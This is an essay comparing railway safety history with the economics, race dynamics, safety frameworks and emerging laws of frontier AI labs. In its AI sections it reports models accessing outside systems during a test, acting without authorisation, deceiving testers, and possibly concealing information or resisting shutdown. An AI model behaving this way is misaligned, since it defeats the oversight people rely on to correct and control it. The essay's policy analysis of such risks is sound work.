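A company could fit the equipment and then let it break. The Interstate Commerce Commission appointed its first equipment inspector in 1899 and had 31 by 1913. McChord, a member of the Commission, reported in *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (1913) that inspectors found defects in 312 of every 1,000 cars they examined in 1904, and in 45 of every 1,000 in 1911. The Supreme Court also helped by ruling in 1908 that a railway was liable for defective equipment even if it had taken reasonable care to maintain it.

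Congress also had to correct the law. The 1893 Act required a "sufficient" number of cars in each train to have power brakes, which McChord says was too vague to enforce. A second Act in 1903 set the minimum at half the cars, and the Commission raised it to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910. The second Act also covered cars that never left their own state but ran on railways engaged in interstate commerce, closing a gap that had made the first Act hard to enforce.

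### How much safer coupling became

Savage, citing the historian Charles Clark, reports that injuries in switching operations fell by three quarters between 1891 and 1915. The new couplers cannot have caused all of this, because the largest fall in a single year came between 1893 and 1894, when the share of vehicles with automatic couplers hardly changed. The depression better explains that year's drop. Railways employed 11 per cent fewer trainmen in 1894, and those who remained were probably more experienced and had fewer cars to couple.

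The casualty rate then rose until 1896, even though more cars had the new couplers. A recovery in traffic may partly explain the rise, but the danger of joining new couplers to old ones probably contributed too, since the two kinds were thoroughly mixed by 1896. If companies had converted slowly, their men might have faced this danger for decades.

The best evidence that automatic couplers reduced casualties comes from 1896 to 1902, when the share of vehicles fitted with them rose from 41 to 98 per cent and the casualty rate fell by more than 70 per cent. The depression cannot explain this fall, because the railways employed 38 per cent more trainmen by 1902. The federal liability law of 1908 cannot explain it either, because most of the improvement had come by 1902 and the rate was about the same in 1908. According to Aldrich, that law raised what a worker's death cost the company from perhaps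 $200 to $2,000.

Aldrich also gives death rates by cause for American and British trainmen. The third row of this table is calculated from those rates by subtraction. Braking deaths here are those caused by falling from a car or hitting something overhead.

| Deaths per thousand trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
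| American, all other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| British, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

American deaths from coupling fell by 55 per cent and from braking by 38 per cent, while deaths from other causes rose by more than a quarter. So railway work was not simply becoming safer in every way. (The American coupling rate for 1889 is the same as the one McDonald's figures give for 1893, so it may really belong to that year.)

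The British coupling rate fell by 21 per cent without automatic couplers. If the American rate would have fallen by the same proportion anyway, the new equipment accounts for about three fifths of the American improvement. This estimate is rough because British railways started from a much lower rate and coupled their wagons differently. The law's effect was smaller than the couplers' effect, because some companies would have fitted them by 1901 without it.

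Comparing early and late adopters within the United States would be a better test, but national totals don't separate them. Even figures for each company would mislead, because railways that converted early still received other companies' old cars, and because several early adopters of freight brakes were mountain lines, where the work was different.

The figures also have errors. For 1902, McDonald gives 2,457 trainmen injured in coupling, while the International Labour Office gives 2,113 for all railway employees, a total that should be larger because it includes trainmen. From 1901, companies had to send the Commission monthly accident reports under oath, and better reporting may explain part of the rise after 1902. *Institutional Change, Compensating Differentials, and Accident Risk in American Railroading, 1892–1945* (Kim and Fishback, 1993) describes how liability law changed in stages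 and unions spread to more occupations. These changes make it harder to isolate one law's effect over longer periods.

### Britain without automatic couplers

By 1901 British trainmen were slightly less likely than Americans to die while coupling, although Parliament had never revived the clause that Hicks Beach dropped. In 1908 Colonel Yorke, who chaired a Board of Trade committee on safety appliances, attributed the low British figures mainly to the shunting pole, which let a man couple goods wagons without going between them. He also mentioned better lighting and discipline. He doubted that so few accidents justified the cost and disruption of a new coupler.

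Averages made shunting look safer than it was. Between 1904 and 1913, accidents involving moving vehicles killed 2.35 of every thousand British shunters a year. The International Labour Office compares this with 0.93 per thousand for miners shortly after the First World War. Around 1900 the Board's permanent officials had wanted to make automatic couplers compulsory, but its inspecting officers thought the companies' rules were enough protection. According to the same study, shunters had to break those rules every day, and obeying them strictly would practically have been sabotage.

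Parliament eventually acted on other dangers to railway workers. By Esbester's figures, accidents killed 582 of them and injured 15,584 in 1899. An Act of 1900 let the Board make safety rules for their work, and the Board issued rules in 1902 and 1911. But the death rate from all causes among British trainmen had fallen from 4.26 per thousand in 1889 to 2.21 in 1901, before the first of these rules. The block system, interlocking, better brakes and shorter hours may have contributed.

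### Passengers and collisions

American passengers became safer too, but the 1893 Act explains little of this. Savage gives 24.14 passenger deaths per billion passenger miles in 1890, 15.52 in 1900 and 10.02 in 1910. Nearly all passenger cars already had air brakes before the Act. Better brakes on freight trains may have prevented some collisions, but the spread of block signals is a likelier cause. Companies extended them by more than half between 1906 and 1911, to 76,410 miles, although Congress had still not passed the law the Commission wanted.

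Reported passenger injuries rose over the same twenty years, from 205 to 385 per billion passenger miles. Some of that increase may be due to fuller reporting, since injuries were easier to leave out than deaths. Total deaths on American railways also rose with traffic and peaked in 1910. More than half of those killed between 1890 and 1909 were trespassers, whom brakes and couplers did little to protect.

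Collisions and derailments remained common. McChord counted 61,806 of them in the five years to 1911, with 4,163 deaths. In 23 of 47 collisions that the Commission's inspectors investigated, someone had made a mistake with train orders, the clock or the rules on which train should give way. McChord wanted Congress to make block signals compulsory, but he pointed out that some of the worst collisions had happened on lines that had them, usually because a driver missed or disobeyed a signal. A law on signals would probably have saved lives, but it might not have produced as sharp a fall as the law on couplers did.

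Some effects were impossible to measure. A 1907 law limited the working hours of trainmen and telegraph operators. McChord was sure it had helped the men, who no longer routinely worked 40 to 60 hours at a stretch, but he admitted he could not say whether it had made trains safer.

### Who paid

Between June 1893 and June 1900, the number of American vehicles with automatic couplers rose by almost 1.1 million. At $100 each, close to the estimate the Senate had heard in 1890, equipping them would have cost about $108 million, several times the sum that lobbyists had said would bankrupt the railways. The law's cost was lower than this, because many of the vehicles were new cars that would have needed some kind of coupler anyway.

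The law could not have caused the great wave of bankruptcies that began in 1893, because most companies had not yet spent much on compliance. They did most of the work between 1897 and 1900, as the economy recovered, which was possible because the Commission granted extensions. The extensions also left men working with the old couplers for up to two and a half years longer than Congress had intended.

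The railways recovered at least some of the money, so managers who had treated the new equipment purely as a cost were wrong. The average freight train carried 184 tons in 1893 and 383 tons in 1911, and freight moved per trainman rose by almost 80 per cent. McChord thought the heavier trains would have been impossible without air brakes and automatic couplers. Stronger engines and rails must have helped too, so not all of these gains came from the safety equipment.

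Little evidence suggests that either law raised fares. Esbester describes British companies after 1894 as facing both rising costs and a legal cap on their charges, so they could not easily have passed the expense on to customers. The money probably came from shareholders or savings elsewhere.

Brunner and others had also feared that regulation would freeze technology. The American rules became very detailed. In 1911 the Commission specified the number, size and position of the ladders, steps and handholds on each car, because differences between cars were causing accidents. It gave railways between one and five years to alter most existing cars. But it revised its requirements as equipment improved, and the 1893 Act had never named a particular coupler.

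American freight cars still use descendants of Janney's design, probably less because of the law than because every car must couple with every other, which makes any standard hard to replace. British railways had no such law, and in the 1920s they were still coupling their goods wagons by hand.

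## Are frontier AI labs in the position of those railways?

Frontier labs have taken on enormous fixed costs and begun cutting prices, as the American trunk lines did. But in late 2026 investors were still covering the AI industry's losses, and at least one leading lab was short of capacity, whereas the railways had too much. The strongest pressure on the labs' safety work seems to come from the race to release the next model, which more money does not slow.

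### Revenue, losses and gross margins

The fullest figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It filed documents for a share offering on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results a week later (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects the figures that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave investors.

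| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47 per cent | almost 50 per cent |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.5 billion | –$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | 15 per cent | –109 per cent |
| Result with share-based pay included | –$0.6 billion | about –$13.5 billion |

The adjusted results leave out pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion at OpenAI, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. Anthropic's adjusted result also leaves out $2.0 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. Part of the revenue gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

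Anthropic's headline losses make its business look much worse than it is. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. About $94 billion of that involved no cash leaving the company. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules count a rise in the notes' value as a loss. Over the same months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion, according to Sacra's investment research profile *Anthropic*.

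The largest cost is compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the models. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on it in the third quarter, or 58 per cent of revenue. This figure does not show its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, because it also includes research and training. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that the second-quarter gross margin was running at about 44 per cent. But 52 per cent of that quarter's revenue remained after all compute costs, so the true margin may have been higher, unless Anthropic had other large serving costs. OpenAI's gross margin is even less certain because the figures reported for it do not separate serving from research.

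Google is hard to compare with the other two labs because its parent company does not publish separate accounts for its AI lab. Sacra points out that Google trains and runs its Gemini models on its own chips, which can make serving them cheaper. Google also has a very profitable advertising business. It is the least likely of the three labs to run short of money.

### Price cuts or the next model?

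Hadley's imaginary railway carried freight at a loss because it would have had to pay its interest and repairs anyway. A lab can get into the same position through its contracts for compute. In the October filing, Anthropic listed agreements worth $630 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value, so it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

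Suppose a lab has agreed to pay $60 million a month for enough capacity to process 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. That is $6 per million tokens. If the lab charges $10 and sells all its capacity, it has $40 million left for research and everything else. Then a rival starts charging $5. Matching that price brings in $50 million, which is $10 million less than the compute bill. But if the lab keeps its old price and loses all its customers, it still owes the whole $60 million, so it does better to match the rival, even at $2.

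In the third quarter, Anthropic needed more compute than it had booked and spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts that it said cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. The Baltimore and Ohio, by contrast, had unused capacity during the rate-cutting of 1879 and was hauling empty cars back from Chicago.

Price competition was real but smaller. In the amended filing, Anthropic estimated that price reductions and discounts had taken about $600 million off its revenue growth since the second quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about 3.5 per cent of the quarter's revenue and slightly more than the operating loss of $567 million. Price cuts could therefore account for the whole loss, but so could the short-term compute or the donations. Customers would also have used the models less if prices had been higher.

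According to Dina, OpenAI's price cuts were deeper, and Bloomberg called them aggressive. But the cuts cannot explain most of OpenAI's loss, because with the same usage it would have needed prices about twice as high to break even on the adjusted measure. A likelier explanation is its heavy spending on training and on capacity for customers it does not yet have.

Anthropic could still end up in Hadley's position. By November its commitments had grown to $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, roughly equal to a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Sacra's figures imply an average of about $116 billion a year after that, until the end of 2030. Revenue would have to be about 70 per cent above the third-quarter rate to cover those payments alone. However, *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about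 $214 billion of the total depends on conditions such as partners obtaining finance, or carries a right to withdraw before the arrangement starts.

If demand grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, it will have to pay for capacity it cannot fill, and so may its rivals. Customers could then play the labs off against each other quite easily. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them after each new release. Chinese labs such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek also publish open-weight models, which customers can run through any provider at lower prices. Shippers in Chicago could choose among five trunk lines, but they had no equivalent of open-weight models because they could not run a line themselves.

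### How far investors' money helps

Lack of money is very unlikely to have limited Anthropic's safety work in 2026. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what its compute contracts require over the following year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the October filing it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

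OpenAI depends more on its next round of funding. 吕 cites market reports that OpenAI had cut its target for a new round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and that investors were now considering valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion. At the third-quarter rate of loss, $20 billion would last OpenAI less than six months, though this is only a rough guide because an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI told investors its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier.

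The labs have raised much of their money by selling shares, which gives them some of the protection that British railways had and the Baltimore and Ohio lacked. But payments on compute contracts are more like bond interest, because labs owe them in bad years as well as good ones.

Having money does not guarantee that a company will spend it on safety either, as the London and North Western's choice of brakes showed. Madsen's study of American airlines found more accidents when companies were close to their profit targets. A lab preparing to sell shares may face similar pressure, because it acquires investors who watch its results every quarter, and its managers may come to care about small shortfalls that a private company could ignore. Nobody has yet tested this for AI.

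Many writers who compare AI with the railways consider only the investment. They ask whether the public gains from a bubble even if shareholders lose, as Harford asked historians of the Railway Mania. The railways do somewhat better in this comparison, because an embankment lasts for generations and a chip is out of date within a few years. The comparison also has little bearing on safety. The investment booms left Britain with thousands of miles of useful line, most of which opened without block signals.

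### A model of the race

A lab with plenty of money may still be short of time. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, gives a simple mathematical model of a race in which being first matters more than anything else.

Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that all goes well and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that hurts every team equally.

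A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with no enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.4. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake only by dropping to just under 0.3. That would give it slightly less than a 30 per cent chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If it stays behind, there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader wins safely, which is worth 0.6 to the follower, so its expected payoff is 0.3 and it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting its own precautions and winning. The leader can therefore set its safety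 level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Enmity, with a lead of 0.2 | Safety level the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 per cent |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75 per cent |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 80 per cent |

A smaller lead is also more dangerous. Halving the lead in the second row to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent. Armstrong and his colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, they found that knowing who is ahead can also increase it, because teams that do not know are less sure that a small cut in precautions will decide the race.

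The model does not include money. If investors gave every team the same extra capability, neither the lead nor the risk would change. This is the main difference between the labs' situation and that of Hadley's railways, which would have stopped undercutting each other if someone had paid their interest.

The model has one race with one prize, and no customers, courts or regulators. Later papers changed some of these assumptions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) argues that customers and legal liability normally give companies reasons to make safe products, and that labs can cooperate if they trust each other and lose little when a rival breaks its word. *To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2020) models a race with many rounds, in which a team that skips precautions moves faster but may suffer a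 setback or get caught. If the race is short, the teams that ignore safety win and society is worse off. If it is long, society does better under some conditions when teams take risks, so a rule requiring full precautions everywhere could do harm.

Whether the labs are in a single decisive race or a race with many rounds depends on how large they think the prize is. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. That is close to a single decisive race. Selling coding tools to businesses every month looks more like a race with many rounds.

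### Safety frameworks and rivals

In its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

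The same framework contains an exception for when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements", as quoted by AINews. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly admit the adjustment. It also promised to check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

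Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar provision. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the existing risk. A later version of the policy treats some future safeguards as difficult or impossible without collective action by the industry, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

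These clauses make some sense, because a safeguard on Claude or ChatGPT prevents less harm if anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model. Similarly, an automatic coupler did little good when the next car had a link and pin. But unlike the coupler, a safeguard is still useful when rivals lack it, because it stops a lab's customers from misusing its model and protects the lab from the model's mistakes. The clauses also let the least careful developer influence the standard for everyone else. A clause shows that a lab expects pressure to relax its safeguards, but doesn't prove that it has done so.

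More direct evidence comes from earlier years, most of it about OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but it broke up the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. Better automated tests may explain some of the reduction, but several of the testers quoted thought the time was too short.

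Nobody outside the labs can tell whether this is a trend, because the labs do not regularly publish comparable figures for safety staff, spending or testing time. The Board of Trade at least had returns from the railway companies, though some were unreliable.

Testing time may also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Anthropic warned investors in November that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. 吕 explains this as AI helping to fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company had not concluded that any existing model met the definition. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month safety test will take up as much of the development cycle as a six-month test did before, and skipping it will be more tempting. 吕 warns that safety research and evaluation may not keep up.

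### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best argument against all this. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It wrote that its largest planned reinforcement learning run "remains on hold" while it studied smaller ones.

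On 28 September OpenAI delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's tendency to act without authorisation. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that tests had also found more deception. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

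All this happened while OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter and trailing Anthropic in revenue. If money troubles simply made companies careless, we would have expected the opposite. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in September that the new focus on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

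The circumstances make the delays look less like spontaneous caution. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test of its hacking abilities. Early evidence also suggested that the coming Astra model might reach the Critical level in the company's own framework. Railways, too, were quickest to spend on safety after an accident on their own line. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was already under pressure over the misuse of its models, so it may have acted partly to keep outsiders from stepping in first.

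The company does not seem to think it can keep doing this alone. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), Altman says the industry needs to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still praise competition because it "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". But according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they also say the pause hurt the company's competitive position, and argue that a lab that holds back by itself can lose ground to others. This is the follower's temptation in the race model, seen from the leader's side. The argument also suits a company that would like its rivals to slow down.

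### Customers and owners

Block signals spread early because they let busy railways run more trains. Some AI safety work also has commercial benefits. A business that gives a model access to its files and accounts does not want the model to take unauthorised actions or hide its mistakes, so the faults that delayed GPT-6.1 were also commercial problems. Every lab therefore has a reason to work on such faults, however hard it is competing.

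The reason is weaker when a safeguard protects somebody other than the customer. Anthropic developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers to stop users from tricking its models into giving dangerous help. In an early evaluation, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent. But the filters used a meaningful amount of compute and refused some harmless requests. Customers bear these drawbacks but gain little, because the filters mostly protect other people.

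Anthropic has also given investors an estimate of its revenue from customers who violate its usage policy or commercial terms. According to Sacra, the estimate was 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of the violations are probably harmless to the public, but strict enforcement clearly costs the company money. Publishing the estimate at least lets outsiders ask what the company is doing about the violations.

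A lab's owners could decide to accept such costs. Anthropic has tried to arrange this by giving one special class of shares to its founders and another to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so that ordinary shareholders cannot simply demand higher profits. Victorian railway chairmen who wanted to spend dividend money on brakes did not have this protection.

The arrangement is only as good as the judgment of the people it protects. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and points out that together with employees they can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The London and North Western's trouble with brakes began with a chairman who sincerely distrusted the better kind, so freeing him from his shareholders would not have helped. The founders may also be as eager to win the race as any investor. If they believe the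 world is safer with Anthropic in front, they will see delay itself as dangerous.

### How AI harm differs

A bad collision wrecked a railway's own trains, and in Savage's estimates bystanders bore only a small part of the cost. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the lab's data centres keep running and its other customers may never notice. In this respect a lab is more like a railway whose brakeman lost his fingers than one whose express hit a local train.

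The harm could also exceed the company's value, which gives its owners less reason to prevent it, as happened with nearly bankrupt railways. Anthropic warns in its filing that liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance. A company valued at $1.5 trillion can pay for almost any ordinary accident, so the problem mainly concerns the extreme accidents that safety frameworks exist to prevent, such as an engineered epidemic or the loss of control over a model.

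Some AI failures would also be hard to see. The engineer at Revere knew at once that something had gone wrong, and inspectors could examine the lamps and brakes afterwards. Anthropic warns investors that its models may behave in ways it did not intend, including concealing information and resisting shutdown. A model that conceals what it is doing may cause no visible accident for anyone to investigate. The nearest railway case is the Somerset and Dorset's false return, which was discovered only after a fatal accident.

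Railway safety improved largely through learning from collisions. Each one was terrible but limited, and the railways kept running. Hutchinson could re-create the Armagh excursion train ten days later and send it back up the hill. Labs learn this way too, releasing models gradually and correcting the faults that appear. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, objected in Fortune (2025) that gradual releases may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has dealt with them. Correcting faults after they appear works well enough for most of them, but it would fail for an accident from which people could not recover.

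AI also changes much faster than railway technology did. The automatic brake that did best at Newark in 1875 was still a good choice when Parliament acted in 1889. OpenAI began rewriting its April 2025 framework after about sixteen months. A detailed standard for AI could be obsolete before companies finish complying with it. Brunner's worry about officials choosing the equipment therefore has more force now than it had in 1889.

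AI labs can also make some safety changes faster than the railways could. American railways needed seven years to fit couplers to more than a million vehicles, while a lab can change or withdraw a model on its own servers in a day. It cannot do that with an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and other companies now run it on their own machines. If someone discovers a dangerous fault in it, Moonshot can publish a better version but cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

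## Which outside rules for AI resemble the railway ones?

By late 2026, several laws required frontier labs to report serious incidents and publish their safety rules, much as British railways had to report accidents and equipment before 1889. The European Union could also require a lab to reduce a risk. But the American state laws do not create an inspector to investigate accidents and publish the causes. The Board of Trade relied mainly on such investigations for half a century.

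### Whom the laws cover

California passed the first of three similar state laws in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has the same thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, has them too.

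All three laws are about catastrophes, which they define as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An incident counts only if the model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control.

Large AI developers must publish a safety framework and obey it. The Board of Trade often had to rely on a railway's promise about how it would run a line, and Channing believed that no court would enforce such a promise. By contrast, a state attorney general can seek a fine from a developer that breaks its framework. But the developer writes its own framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

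The EU's AI Act covers more models. Under the Act as adopted, a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American figure, counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. It must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as the cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

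| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, general-purpose models | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

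In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. In the EU, developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The state penalties are tiny for a leading lab. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. At that rate, 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. Small penalties can work if a company has to pay them often enough. The American coupler law of 1893 set a penalty of only $100, but that was about the cost of converting one car, and a railway had thousands of cars. But a lab that skips a safety report before a profitable release may commit only one violation.

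### Requiring reports

From 1842, British railways had to report serious accidents within 48 hours, so a 72-hour deadline is not harsh by comparison. The rules differ more in what companies must report. From 1871, a railway had to report any collision involving a passenger train, even if it injured nobody. The state AI laws mostly require a report after someone has died or been injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies don't have to report even that if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

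This leaves out many warnings. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test. Unless the episode hurt someone or involved deception of the kind described above, California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report it. On the railways, lesser accidents often gave useful warnings. In 1878, eleven years before Armagh, the Great Northern of Ireland learned from Hutchinson's inquiry into a divided train what was wrong with its brakes, but did nothing about it.

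The states do require one kind of early warning. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, by default every three months. The requirement covers the period before release, when the public cannot see a model.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *AI Act Documents*, creates the duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily, sets more precise deadlines. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, even if they only reasonably suspect that their model caused it, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment.

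### Investigating accidents

After a lab reports an incident in California, the state's Office of Emergency Services must review the report. The law does not require the office to investigate the incident itself, or give it the powers railway inspectors had from 1871 to enter premises, summon staff and demand papers. New York and Illinois also require officials to review reports without giving them these powers. New York's new AI office, part of the state's financial regulator, can at least write further rules, including on what developers must disclose after an incident.

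The public will learn little from the reviews. All three states exempt incident reports from their freedom of information laws. Officials will instead produce annual reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois.

After Abbots Ripton, other railways learned from a published account of the frozen signals to keep their own signals at danger. Death totals would have been nearly useless for this.

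Officials have a better reason to keep AI incidents secret than they had with railway accidents. Nobody could wreck a train by reading about frozen signals, but an account of how someone tricked a model into helping with a weapon might help others do the same. Investigators could publish the cause and withhold the method. The state laws already let developers make similar redactions in the documents they publish, so there seems to be little reason to keep every incident report secret.

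The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, is closest to having an inspector's powers. It can demand documents and get access to a model to test it. It has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail, much as the Board of Trade usually tried to persuade companies first. Wilson Sonsini's list of the Office's powers does not include publishing accident inquiries.

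The office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A frontier model also takes much longer to examine than a brake or a signal did.

### Comparing companies

The railway returns of 1873 and 1878 made companies comparable because Parliament required them all to fill in the same form. The AI laws set no common form. California specifies ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the lab tests for dangerous capabilities and protects its models from theft, but each lab describes its approach in its own words. Before or when it releases a model, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Illinois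 requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make them easier to collect but not necessarily easier to compare.

Labs could report on a common form how many days outsiders had to test each model, how many people worked on safety, and how much computing power those people used. Labs might not want to reveal some of this to rivals. They might also fill in the form misleadingly, as the Somerset and Dorset did, so somebody would have to check it.

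Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and asks whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. The railway record suggests that disclosure helps most when a safety measure also benefits the company. Returns worked better for block signalling, which let companies run more trains, than for brakes.

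### Access for outside evaluators

California requires a lab to disclose how it uses outside evaluators but doesn't require it to use any. Developers that sign the EU's Code must submit a safety report before releasing a model, and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists external evaluations among the report's contents. Otherwise, labs mostly decide how much access outside evaluators get.

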